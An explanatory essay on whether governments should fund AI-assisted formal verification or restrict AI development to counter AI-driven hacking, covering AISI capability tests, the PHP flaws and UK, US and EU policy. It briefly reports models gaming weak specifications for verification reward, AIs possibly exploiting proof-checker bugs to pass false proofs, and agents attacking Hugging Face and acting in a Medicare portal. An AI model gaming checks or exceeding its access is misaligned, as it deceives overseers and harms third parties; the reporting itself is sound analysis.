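# Funding formal verification or restricting AI development: how governments should respond to cyber risk

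## Formal verification and the rise in AI-driven hacking

Formal verification is the use of machine-checked mathematics to prove that a program, or its design, meets a written specification. Computer scientists such as Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra laid its foundations in the 1960s, but for decades it was a specialist technique, worth the effort only for software such as operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptography. By 2026 it had also become a public policy question, because AI models had begun to find and exploit software flaws faster than many organisations could repair them. Governments could fund software that comes with a proof of its security, with AI writing much of the proof, or they could slow or restrict the AI models that create the danger. Some people want both, and others think the money would be better spent on ordinary defences.

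### How a proof about software works

Formal verification starts with a specification, a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. A person or a tool then constructs a proof, a chain of small logical steps showing that the code meets the specification. A proof checker, itself a small program, accepts the proof only if every step follows. The proof's trusted base is everything that is assumed to work correctly, which includes the hardware, the proof checker and any unverified code that the program relies on.

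A small example shows the parts at work. Many programs receive data from outside, such as a name typed into a web form, and copy it into a buffer, a block of memory of fixed size. Suppose the buffer `dst` holds 64 bytes, numbered 0 to 63, and the sender states a length `n`:

```
copy(dst, src, n):
    if n > 65: refuse
    i = 0
    while i < n:
        dst[i] = src[i]
        i = i + 1
```

The programmer miscounted and wrote 65 instead of 64. When `n` is 65, the last pass through the loop writes to position 64, which is outside the buffer and may hold something the program depends on. This is a memory-safety flaw, a bug that lets a program read or write memory it should not. Attackers who can overwrite the right bytes can sometimes take over the program.

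A careful tester might try lengths of 0, 1, 10 and 64, then check that the function refuses 66 and 10,000. The function passes all six tests. If `n` is a 32-bit number, it has 4,294,967,296 possible values, and only 65 triggers the bug. Even a test with 65 might pass, because a single stray byte often causes no visible crash.

The proof instead starts from a specification that, for every `n` and every content of `src`, each write to `dst[i]` must have i between 0 and 63. The loop writes only while i < n, so i is at most n − 1. The check allows any n up to 65, so i can be shown only to be at most 64. The specification requires at most 63, so the proof checker rejects the proof. Once the programmer changes 65 to 64, the proof succeeds, because i ≤ n − 1 ≤ 63, and i starts at 0 and only increases. (A full proof also states a loop invariant, here 0 ≤ i ≤ n, and shows by induction that every pass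 through the loop preserves it.) The proof doesn't require running the program, and it holds for every `n` because it doesn't depend on a particular value.

Such a proof can establish less than it seems to. A function that copies nothing would satisfy the same specification, since it never writes past the end. Weak specifications are a practical problem when AI does the work. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained language models to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The reward for verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the tasks. Human experts also make mistakes in specifications. The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites work from 2024 that found ten specification bugs in real-world libraries,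 including an Amazon encryption library.

The specification also does not cover reading. If the sender claims a length of 60 bytes but supplies only 10, the function also copies the 50 bytes next to the message in memory. If the program later sends the buffer back, it leaks those bytes. Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, was this kind of over-read.

A proof can also fail to apply to a real program because computer arithmetic differs from ordinary mathematics. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) shows the factorial function written almost identically in two programming languages, OCaml and Haskell. For the factorial of 30, the Haskell program returns the right answer, a 33-digit number, but the OCaml program returns 458793068007522304, because OCaml's ordinary whole numbers have a fixed width and wrap round when they grow too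 large. A proof about ideal whole numbers would therefore hold for the Haskell program but not for the OCaml one. The copying function can fail in a similar way. If the check treats `n` as a number that may be negative and the copying routine does not, a length of −1 passes the check and then becomes 4,294,967,295. To avoid such errors, a verifier needs a formal semantics, which is a mathematical account of what each expression in the language does. Some old languages have no complete formal semantics, notably COBOL, which is still used in finance and government.

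Formal verification uses two families of tools. In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), the user controls every step of the proof and the software checks it. Languages such as Dafny, F* and Verus attach the proof to the code and use automatic solvers for the routine logic. Proofs take longer to write in proof assistants, but they can express more.

Formal verification suits AI unusually well because a proof checker applies the same rules whoever or whatever wrote the proof. In AI-assisted verification, AI models write specifications, code or proofs, and a proof checker then checks the proofs. A bad proof wastes computing time, but a sound checker will reject it. The specification has no comparable safeguard, so somebody still has to know what the software is meant to do.

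### Testing, fuzzing and memory-safe languages

Proof is the most demanding of several ways to find or prevent flaws. Ordinary testing runs a program on chosen inputs. A fuzzer runs it on random inputs, often millions of them, and detects crashes. A good fuzzer would probably find the bad length in the copying function within minutes, because such tools favour values near a limit. An organisation can also hire a red team, people or AI agents who attack a system to test it. These methods cost much less than a proof, and each flaw they find is real, but they give no reason to think that they have found every flaw. Bernardi and colleagues cite a bug in DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, that extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing all missed. Engineers found it only when they applied formal methods to the design.

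Memory-safe languages prevent a whole class of bugs without requiring programmers to write proofs. In Rust, the best-known recent example, a program that tries to write past the end of an array stops with an error before it can damage neighbouring memory. Researchers have formally verified the rules that Rust's compiler enforces, but not the compiler itself, so users still have to trust the compiler. Rust also doesn't prevent a login routine from letting in the wrong person, because that routine may handle memory correctly. A formal proof can rule out that kind of error, as well as cryptographic errors and timing faults between parallel processes, provided that someone has specified the correct behaviour.

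In practice, engineers often combine proof with testing. Amazon's authorization language Cedar has a specification in Lean, and Tan notes that its engineers test the production code, written in Rust, against that specification. The proofs apply to the Lean version, and the tests check that the software customers use matches it. Proving the production code itself correct takes far more work. The proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, took some 20 person-years.

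### How fast AI systems are learning to attack

Much of the public evidence on AI and hacking comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of hacking task the model completes 80% of the time. The length of a task is AISI's estimate of how long it would take a human expert. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

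In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow nearly threefold at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, far exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they marked a one-off jump or a new, faster trend.

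AISI's estimate is less certain than it looks because only six of the exercises would take an expert eight hours or longer, and few of those six have timings from actual people. The newest models solved nearly all of them, so the test can no longer measure the best models. However, AISI capped how much text each model could process per task, so the results understate what the models can do with a higher limit. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an independent estimate by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm. Lyptus tested models on 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. It used a 50% success rate where AISI used 80%, so the task lengths are not comparable, but the growth rates are close.

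AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must chain many steps together. One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps across about 20 machines. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, this would take human experts roughly 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six out of ten attempts. But the network was small and undefended, and AISI had planted the weaknesses that made the attack possible.

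AISI then built a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, and published the results on 1 December 2026. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research domains, a dedicated workstation for administrators, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on each machine. It contains no planted route to the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research domain in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that "it was solved the first time we used it".

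This is the strongest public result so far, but it has many qualifications. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders watched the network. One of Windows' main protections for stored credentials was off for technical reasons, and a router configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Proofs about the code of the programs on the network would not have caught that mistake. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could on their own compromise some share of British company networks in the condition the NCSC commonly finds them. A few months earlier, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a security firm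 that evaluates AI models, had found that GPT-6 Astra consistently exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Together, the two tests show that the limit of AI's hacking ability is closer to well-run networks than it was in the spring, but they do not show where it lies because they used different targets.

How long only a few actors have such abilities depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. Anyone can download and run these models, and nobody can withdraw access afterwards. AISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, the best open-weight model it had tested, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. The gap was six to ten months for models from early to mid-2025. Haigh expects open-weight models comparable to Astra during 2027.

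### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, governments in several countries took websites offline because of two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of the world's websites. Researchers had found the flaws using AI.

Both were memory errors. PHP protects people who write websites in it from such errors, but the interpreter, the program that runs PHP code, is mostly written in C, which lacks that protection. The PHP team (2026) explains in *PHP 8.6.0 RC5 available for testing* that in one of them, running out of memory during a request could leave internal data half prepared, and the clean-up code might then treat it as valid. The other flaw let data from one visitor's request outlive the memory that held it, so a later request could use what was no longer there. Either flaw could allow an attacker to run commands on the server without logging in.

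A proof of the property in the copying example would not have caught either flaw, because neither is a write past the end of a buffer. A broader specification that also forbids the use of freed or half-prepared memory would in principle have ruled out both. The simpler error still occurs, too. Soon afterwards, the PHP team rebuilt its Windows packages to fix an out-of-bounds write in Brotli, a data-compression library that the packages include.

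The security firm Calif found the PHP flaws in August with GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI had paid for. Wiz, a security firm owned by Google, found them independently some weeks later, also with AI models. *Govt sites go down after AI finds 'critical' PHP vulnerabilities* (Information Age, 2026) quotes Wiz's researchers as saying that the underlying errors had been in the code for decades, but that turning them into a working attack took a chain of steps at the edge of what human researchers could practically manage. AI made those steps easier, which shows that old software can become less safe even when nobody changes its code.

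The developers kept the flaws confidential while they prepared a fix. Details leaked on 20 October, the day before the planned release, after Calif accidentally published a video of the attack. The US National Security Agency (NSA) told organisations to install the fix immediately or disconnect. According to Khaleej Times' *Websites go dark as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026), the sites that went offline included the Dutch national identity service DigiD and local government sites in France, including that of the Paris police.

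These shutdowns were precautions, not the result of break-ins. Australia's cyber agency said it knew of no active exploitation. The headline of Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline* overstates the article's content, in which the head of the PHP Foundation describes the attack code then in circulation as incomplete and non-working. However, NDTV Profit's *Government Websites Go Offline In Europe After Critical PHP Flaws Uncovered* cites a Reuters report that some companies had detected early signs of attacks.

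### The outages of November 2026

Three weeks later, a run of failures in the United States looked to many people like the attack they had been expecting. Microsoft's email service failed on Thursday 12 November. On Friday, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped all departures for four and a half hours, the longest halt to American air travel since September 2001. A fault at the bank JPMorgan Chase disrupted payments on Monday, and Apple and the NSA's own network had failures on Tuesday.

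Officials found no attack behind these outages. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that they were separate and resulted from maintenance and technical changes. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* gives mundane causes. At an aviation facility in Arkansas, work to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple an internal update. The NSA's outage has the clearest link to AI. The agency cited routine maintenance, but Clayton attributed the outage to the repairs for the PHP flaws, as Khaleej Times' *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026) reports.

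The two proposed explanations are ageing systems and hurried patches, and the evidence for each varies by case. The grounding of flights, by far the most disruptive event, fits the first and has no known connection with AI. Outside experts complained that the public had seen little detail. Herbert Lin of Stanford University, in the Los Angeles Times' *'It's not fine'* (2026), thought it very unlikely that a common agent was behind the failures, but was not ready to rule it out. There may not have been much of a wave. An analyst at the federal cyber agency CISA compared the week with the previous 52 and found outages "up a little bit", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026).

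The episode does illustrate that repairs carry their own risks. Arun Sundararajan of New York University told ABC News that flaw detection had improved dramatically but that "we don't have a correction system that's equally sped up".

### The choice before governments

The policy dispute is about how governments should respond to that mismatch. They could fund software that needs fewer emergency repairs because it has been proved free of the most common flaws, or use law and diplomacy to restrict the AI models that expose those flaws. They could also do both, or spend the money on patching, monitoring and replacing old systems.

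The word "restriction" causes a good deal of confusion here. It covers any rule or agreement that limits, delays or sets conditions on training or releasing AI models, and people who argue about it often have different measures in mind:

- A pause stops the training of models above some level of capability, for a fixed time or until developers meet stated conditions.
- Pacing slows frontier development deliberately, usually by coordination between companies or states, without stopping it. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and Elon Musk called for a coordinated slowdown in 2026, after incidents such as the one in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.
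- Licensing makes training or release depend on a government's permission. A developer who qualifies may go as fast as it likes.
- Staged release gives a capable model to selected users before others, or withholds some of its features. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed Astra because of its hacking ability and, within days, offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes.

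None of these measures can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Staged release gives defenders a head start of roughly four to seven months, if open-weight models keep trailing frontier models by that much. It also assumes that developers keep building better models, so a person can consistently favour staged release and oppose a pause. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes heavy regulation, arguing that defenders can stay ahead only if frontier development continues and they have access to the results. A pause would leave the AI systems that write proofs for formal verification at roughly their present ability, apart from gains in the tools around them, while a staged release could give verifiers stronger ones first.

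## What governments now fund and what they restrict

By December 2026 governments had begun both to fund formal verification and to regulate AI models. In the UK, where the sums are easiest to compare, the government was spending £20m of its new money for cyber defence on AI-assisted verification and several times as much on finding flaws and responding to attacks. The US federal government had programmes to bring formal methods into defence software, and it tested AI models only with the companies' consent. The European Union had the strongest legal powers, including the power to order a model off its market.

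### ARIA's call for proven software

On 20 May 2026 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, offered £20m for software with machine-checked proofs of its key security properties. In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA expects applicants to make AI central to the work. It wants to find out whether AI has made proofs fast and cheap enough to protect software that people use.

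ARIA planned to fund three to six "blue teams" to build and formally verify software, at about £2.5–3.5m each, and one red team to attack that software, at £2–3m. A typical blue team would have two to four people, so the blue teams might employ fewer than 25 in total. ARIA expects teams to budget an average of up to £200,000 for computing per eight-week sprint. About seven sprints fit between September 2026 and the end of the programme in November 2027, so computing could take up to £1.4m, or roughly half of a team's funding.

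Each sprint has three stages:

1. For six weeks, the blue team builds a component and proves that it meets a stated specification under a stated threat model, which is an account of what the attacker can do. The red team can watch all of this work.
2. For one week, the red team tries to break the component. It reports what it tried and supplies evidence that lets others reproduce any success.
3. In the last week, the blue team studies the report and agrees its next target with ARIA.

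The short sprints let ARIA set harder targets as AI models improve.

ARIA gives three reasons for paying people to attack software that comes with a proof: the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may omit a real route of attack, and the trusted base may contain an assumption that fails in use. A red team facing the corrected copying function, for example, would try the over-read that the specification does not rule out, rather than a write past the end of the buffer.

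A one-week test is limited, especially as the red team may have to attack up to five components at once. AI agents as fast as those in AISI's Zero Energy exercise could still make many attempts in that time. But real attackers have no deadline, so a component that survives the week may be compromised later.

The call favours components that many other systems depend on, or that stand between trusted and untrusted parts of a network. One example is SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. A team could first verify the code that reads incoming messages and checks who is logging in, then extend the proof in steps to a complete SSH server that could replace existing ones. Another example is software that decides which devices on a private network may reach each other. The proof for this software would assume that the encrypted connection and the process that issues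 identities work correctly, so it would not cover an identity issued to the wrong person.

ARIA also invites work on proof checkers. AI systems search for proofs so persistently that they may find a bug in the checker and produce a false proof that it accepts. The usual assurance that nobody needs to trust the AI holds only if the checker is sound.

The call concerns what ARIA terms "pure cyber", meaning attacks that exploit the behaviour of code. It excludes attacks that use other routes, such as phishing, misconfiguration and compromised suppliers. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks worldwide.

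ARIA also judges teams on their plans for adoption, because formally verified software improves security only if people install it. Teams own what they build, but if they have taken no steps towards commercial use or deployment within 12 months of the project's end, ARIA can reassign the commercial rights or require the teams to release the software openly. Teams must publish all specifications and proofs so that outsiders can check what each proof covers.

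ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a £59m programme that originally planned to demonstrate its methods in physical and industrial settings, such as energy networks, but later turned to cybersecurity. ARIA changed course because AI had advanced faster than it had projected. In particular, it concluded that events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A supporter of restriction could reply that this conclusion reflects what happened when governments imposed few limits, and is weak evidence of what stricter limits would achieve.

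### Keystone and the wait for results

One funded project is Keystone, a collaboration between Imperial College London and EPFL, a Swiss technical university. It aims to build formally verified software that takes in users' requests, runs a large language model and returns its answers. One processor often handles several customers' requests together, so a flaw could expose one customer's text to another or stop the service for everyone.

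Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial and a member of the team, argues that this software has an unusually clean specification. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and the calculation behind each new token is a well-defined mathematical function of the model's parameters and the tokens before it. Fast implementations take shortcuts, such as storing work done for one request and reusing it for another. The team has to prove that the program still computes the same function with these shortcuts.

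Such a proof would also show that one customer's words cannot alter another's answer, because the function takes only one customer's tokens as input. It would not by itself keep the service running during an attack or stop leaks through timing. If the service answers stored requests faster, a patient attacker may be able to work out what other people have asked. The team would need further specifications to cover those risks.

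Donaldson's view is useful evidence because he spent years disappointed by formal methods. From around 2014 he worked on fuzzing instead, which found real bugs in programs with millions of lines of code while proofs were still limited to small ones. He returned to formal methods because the leading AI models of late 2025 seemed to him much better at writing proofs than earlier models. But he still presents Keystone as a way to find out how much of the promise is real.

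Little public information is available about the programme's progress. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page that it will announce the successful teams "in the coming months", although Donaldson cites a separate ARIA page about Keystone from October. ARIA originally planned to review later applications about once a month, but it now reviews them quarterly and may make no awards in a given round.

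On the original timetable, the first week of attacks would have fallen in mid-October 2026, but no results appear to be public. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs, but that requirement does not mention the red team's reports. Under the call, those reports should be clear enough to serve as a credible external record. Unless ARIA releases them, outsiders will know what the teams claim to have proved but not how well the software withstood the attacks.

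### The UK's October 2026 package

The British government's larger commitments followed the PHP flaws. On 24 October, within days of the website shutdowns, the Treasury announced a set of AI measures for that month's Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes these sums for security:

- £120m more for AISI, to test AI models and develop technical standards.
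- £70m for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which will use AI tools to look for flaws across critical infrastructure and the wider economy.
- £60m for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend British networks. This includes a £25m fund for British AI and cybersecurity firms.
- £165m for protection against biological threats, which is outside the cyber dispute.

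None of the items is earmarked for formal verification, but some of the £25m fund could go to it, as could part of a separate £60m for research and development in areas including AI security and assurance.

SecurityWeek (2026) reports that the head of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, described a blueprint for the Cyber Shield in May. The NCSC set out more detailed plans in July and asked universities, infrastructure operators and AI companies to take part.

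The vulnerability centre and the Cyber Shield together receive £130m, six and a half times the budget of ARIA's call. Other figures widen the gap but are hard to add up. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports £154m to strengthen cyber defences, which may include some or all of the £130m, and £40m for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade body techUK, puts AI security at more than £415m, but about two-fifths of that is for biosecurity. *New cyber action plan to tackle threats and strengthen public services* announces a £210m plan to protect the government's own departments.

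The case for spending on detection and repair is that it already produces measurable results. In a speech on 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that the government's monitoring service had helped to cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Infosecurity Magazine reports that government teams using frontier AI found and patched more than 400 flaws in public-sector systems. These are the government's own figures, and they do not show how many flaws remain, but ARIA's programme has not yet produced comparable results.

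Neither kind of spending deals with attacks that begin by deceiving an employee. James Mackay, whose company MetaCompliance sells security training, told Professional Security that many attacks start with human error and that AI is making them harder to spot. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but ARIA also does not expect proofs to prevent such attacks.

### American money for formal methods

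In the United States, most of the public effort comes from the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques* (Daigle, 2025) reports that DARPA announced a Resilient Software Systems Accelerator in June 2025. The accelerator offers seed funding to defence companies that work with makers of formal-methods tools. The companies apply the tools, measure the effect and estimate how much work adopting them would take. Daigle gives no budget for the accelerator.

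Kathleen Fisher, who announced the accelerator as head of DARPA's information office, said that it was offering "tried-and-true technology that is ready for widespread adoption". It is based on the premise that existing tools are good enough and that the obstacle is adoption. Fisher is now chief executive of ARIA, whose call is based on the premise that proofs have historically been too slow and expensive, but that AI could change this. Each premise may be right for different software. DARPA's confidence came partly from HACMS, an earlier programme whose hardened software withstood red-team attacks when installed in real vehicles. The agency's deputy director, Rob McHenry, went further than Fisher and told the audience that it was "the last day of the cyber-vulnerability era", 16 months before the PHP flaws came to light.

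DARPA also has two longer research programmes in this area. PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems) develops tools that help ordinary software engineers write proofs and keep them up to date as the code changes. TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) aims to convert old C programs into Rust automatically. Rust prevents most memory-safety flaws without a proof of each program, so TRACTOR is more a substitute for full verification than an example of it.

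The Senate Armed Services Committee has called for a plan to move formal methods into production. A plan costs little, but it doesn't protect any systems by itself. It would matter much more if the Pentagon then paid for proofs in its contracts or made them a condition of winning a contract.

DARPA has also paid for automated repair. Its two-year AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, was a contest to build AI systems that find and fix software flaws. Seven teams reached the final. Axios reports that Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the $4m first prize. The contest's open-source tools could help organisations such as rural hospitals and water systems, which seldom have the staff to protect their own networks. These organisations are also unlikely to write proofs, but they could use software that others have proved correct.

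### Restrictions with legal force

The European Commission has the broadest legal powers over AI models. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and heavier duties on those whose models pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including through simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

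Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

These powers go well beyond anything in British or American law, but they have limits. Developers don't need the Commission's permission to train or release a model, as they would under a licensing system. A withdrawal applies only in the EU, so attackers elsewhere could keep using the model against European networks. A recall, like other restrictions, can't stop people from using copies of open-weight models they have already downloaded.

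American states have passed narrower laws. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1m per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, contains similar duties and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Both laws are restrictions in the broad sense because they set conditions on developers, but neither makes a developer wait for approval. Fines of this size are small for companies with revenues in the billions. The laws may also face legal challenges, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to contest state AI laws.

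The UK has no comparable law on frontier models, though ministers plan to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the changes would cover reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, and reviewing serious incidents. Neal Swaelens, head of Manifold Security, said a reporting duty would depend on which organisations it covered, how it defined an incident, and whether companies noticed the incident. He cited an OpenAI agent's activity in an Australian Medicare portal, which took months to come to light.

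AISI cannot compel developers to hand over their models, and its access also depends on the US government. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using such models, and AISI had only recently resumed its tests when Narayan spoke in October. If access is blocked again, the extra £120m will pay for less testing.

### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

The federal government has relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. In June 2026 Trump told his administration to develop tests for the hacking abilities of advanced American models, and officials completed a voluntary framework by early August. PYMNTS's *White House Finalizes Voluntary AI Cybersecurity Testing Framework* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, notes that the White House had not disclosed how it would run the tests, which benchmarks it would use or how it would share the results.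 Without those details, outsiders cannot tell what it means that a model has been tested.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so it adds scrutiny only if the companies cooperate.

In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force on advanced AI, to urge a national strategy for AI safety and cyber defence. They wrote again on 18 November, after the outages, to warn that defences were not keeping pace with AI's ability to find and exploit weaknesses. The second letter asked for faster deployment of defensive AI tools and strong security standards for autonomous agents. The letters are not binding, but they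 suggest that the two parties may find it easier to agree on better defences than on a pause. Standards for agents would become a restriction only if Congress or a regulator made them binding and tied them to the release of models.

No federal law requires an American company to test an AI model or delay its release, even if the model can take over a well-defended network within hours. The White House's tests are voluntary. California can require the company to publish its safety policies, and the European Commission can act if the company offers the model in the EU. But the company decides whether to release the model in the United States, and companies also made their own decisions to pause or delay in 2026.

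### How the commitments compare

The table compares British and American spending and lists the main restrictions in the UK, the United States and the EU. It leaves out AISI's £120m because AISI tests models and does not itself defend networks.

| | Money for proofs | Money for other cyber defence | Restrictions in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £20m ARIA call, within a £59m programme | £70m vulnerability centre; £60m Cyber Shield; £40m agentic security unit; £210m government cyber plan | No specific law on training or releasing frontier models; reporting duties planned |
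| United States | DARPA's accelerator and PROVERS | AI Cyber Challenge, with a $4m first prize; TRACTOR | No binding federal rule on release; California's transparency law, with New York's from January 2027 |
| EU | Not compared | Not compared | Duties to evaluate models, reduce risks and report incidents; fines; power to seek withdrawal or recall |

The British government has put far more money into finding flaws and responding to attacks than into preventing flaws by proof, although the comparison is rough because the sums cover different periods and purposes. Ministers could spend this way without doubting formal verification, since a research programme normally costs less than a national service, and hospitals and councils need protection now for software that nobody will have verified for years.

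A shortage of experts may also limit how much money the field can use. ARIA said from the start that it would keep its call open if it did not find suitable teams. A much larger budget might therefore have to pay for training or better AI tools before it could produce much verified software.

Both governments' spending is hard to reconcile with a lasting halt to AI development. The Cyber Shield, the vulnerability centre and ARIA's blue teams all depend on capable AI models, and ARIA designed its programme expecting its teams to get better ones.

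## The case for funding verified software rather than slowing AI

The argument for paying for verified software instead of slowing AI combines four claims:

- Attackers have the advantage because people build software with flaws, and proofs can rule those flaws out.
- AI can write the proofs without anyone having to trust it, because a proof checker confirms every step.
- Everyone gains from verified software, but no single company gains enough to pay for it, so the state should.
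- Slowing AI would deprive defenders of better tools, and it could not bind every country or recall models that people have already downloaded.

Only the claim about slowing AI is an argument against restriction. The others support funding verified software, and a government could accept them while also limiting AI. ARIA, DARPA's leaders, the verification firm Galois and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, argue for proofs, while the Cato Institute argues against slowing AI.

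### Flawed software as the source of the attacker's advantage

An attacker needs only one way into a system, so defenders have to secure all of them. ARIA accepts that this favours attackers today, but calls their advantage "an artefact of how we currently build software". An attacker on a network can only send data to a program, and the attack succeeds if some input makes the program do something its designers did not intend. ARIA argues that if engineers specify everything the program may do, and prove that the code never does anything else, no such input exists.

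The conclusion follows only if the specification is complete and the proof covers every layer down to the hardware. A compiler can introduce a flaw into correct source code, and the processor may also have flaws. ARIA therefore wants proofs to extend from source code to the compiled program and eventually to the design of the chip. Often nobody can yet state what such a proof should show, because manufacturers typically describe a processor's instructions only in ambiguous prose documents hundreds of pages long. ARIA's phrase describes a goal that may be decades away for most software, although small components could reach it much sooner.

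Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that the alternative, finding and fixing flaws faster, is a race that defenders will lose. Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other AI models to fix 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois finds this alarming because attackers can search with similar models. Even a thorough search by developers can leave flaws for attackers to find. If a program has 100 exploitable flaws and its developers have a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance that they miss at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

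The calculation is too pessimistic if both sides use similar tools, because they will tend to find the same flaws. Calif and Wiz, for example, independently found the same two PHP flaws. Developers who search first with the best model may leave few flaws for attackers with weaker models to find, but that protection lasts only until attackers get a better model than the developers used. A sound proof still holds when that happens, because it shows that no input can trigger the flaws it rules out.

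Galois goes too far when it describes proving a system correct as "the last patch you need". Engineers have to update a proof when the code changes and still patch flaws that the specification did not cover. Galois also sells verification work, so it would benefit from the spending it recommends.

DARPA's leaders made a similar case without relying on future AI. When the agency announced its accelerator, Rob McHenry said it was "no longer OK to accept the risk of cyber-vulnerabilities", Daigle reports. Speakers at the event from Amazon Web Services, Sandia National Laboratories and the US Air Force described how they already used formal methods. If McHenry is right that existing tools are good enough, governments could fund their adoption even during a pause in AI development.

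### A proven core inside unproven software

Most programs are too large and too loosely specified to verify in full. Buterin's post "A shallow dive into formal verification", which Kumar's *AI + Formal Verification* dates to 18 May 2026, proposes dividing systems into verified cores and less important edges, according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*. The edges run in sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach.

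A banking app, for example, could be split into a verified core and unverified edges. The core would hold the secret keys, check each payment against the account's rules and sign it. The edges would draw the screen, show messages and open attachments. They could make a payment only by sending a request to the core, so an attacker who took over the code that opens attachments couldn't sign one. Engineers would have to verify only the core and the barrier around it, which might be a small fraction of the app. However, an attacker who controlled the screen could trick the customer into approving a payment to someone else by showing a false recipient. Moving the display into the core could prevent this, but engineers would then have more code to verify.

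Buterin was replying to people who thought that AI's skill at finding bugs would make secure code impossible. He is more optimistic, but Inabinet reports in *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* that he does not think verification solves every security problem. Proofs can rest on overlooked assumptions or miss weaknesses in hardware. AI also makes it easy to produce large amounts of code that nobody understands well, so the unverified code around verified cores may grow faster than the cores themselves.

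Buterin has a stake in the argument, since his post presents Ethereum as an important secure core, according to Coinlive. Blockchains are also unusually good candidates for proof, because their programs control money directly and victims can seldom reverse a theft. Buterin also expects proofs to make software faster, because programmers could write highly optimised low-level code and prove that it matches a simpler specification. That would give companies a reason to verify code even if they cared little about security.

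### Proofs from an AI that nobody has to trust

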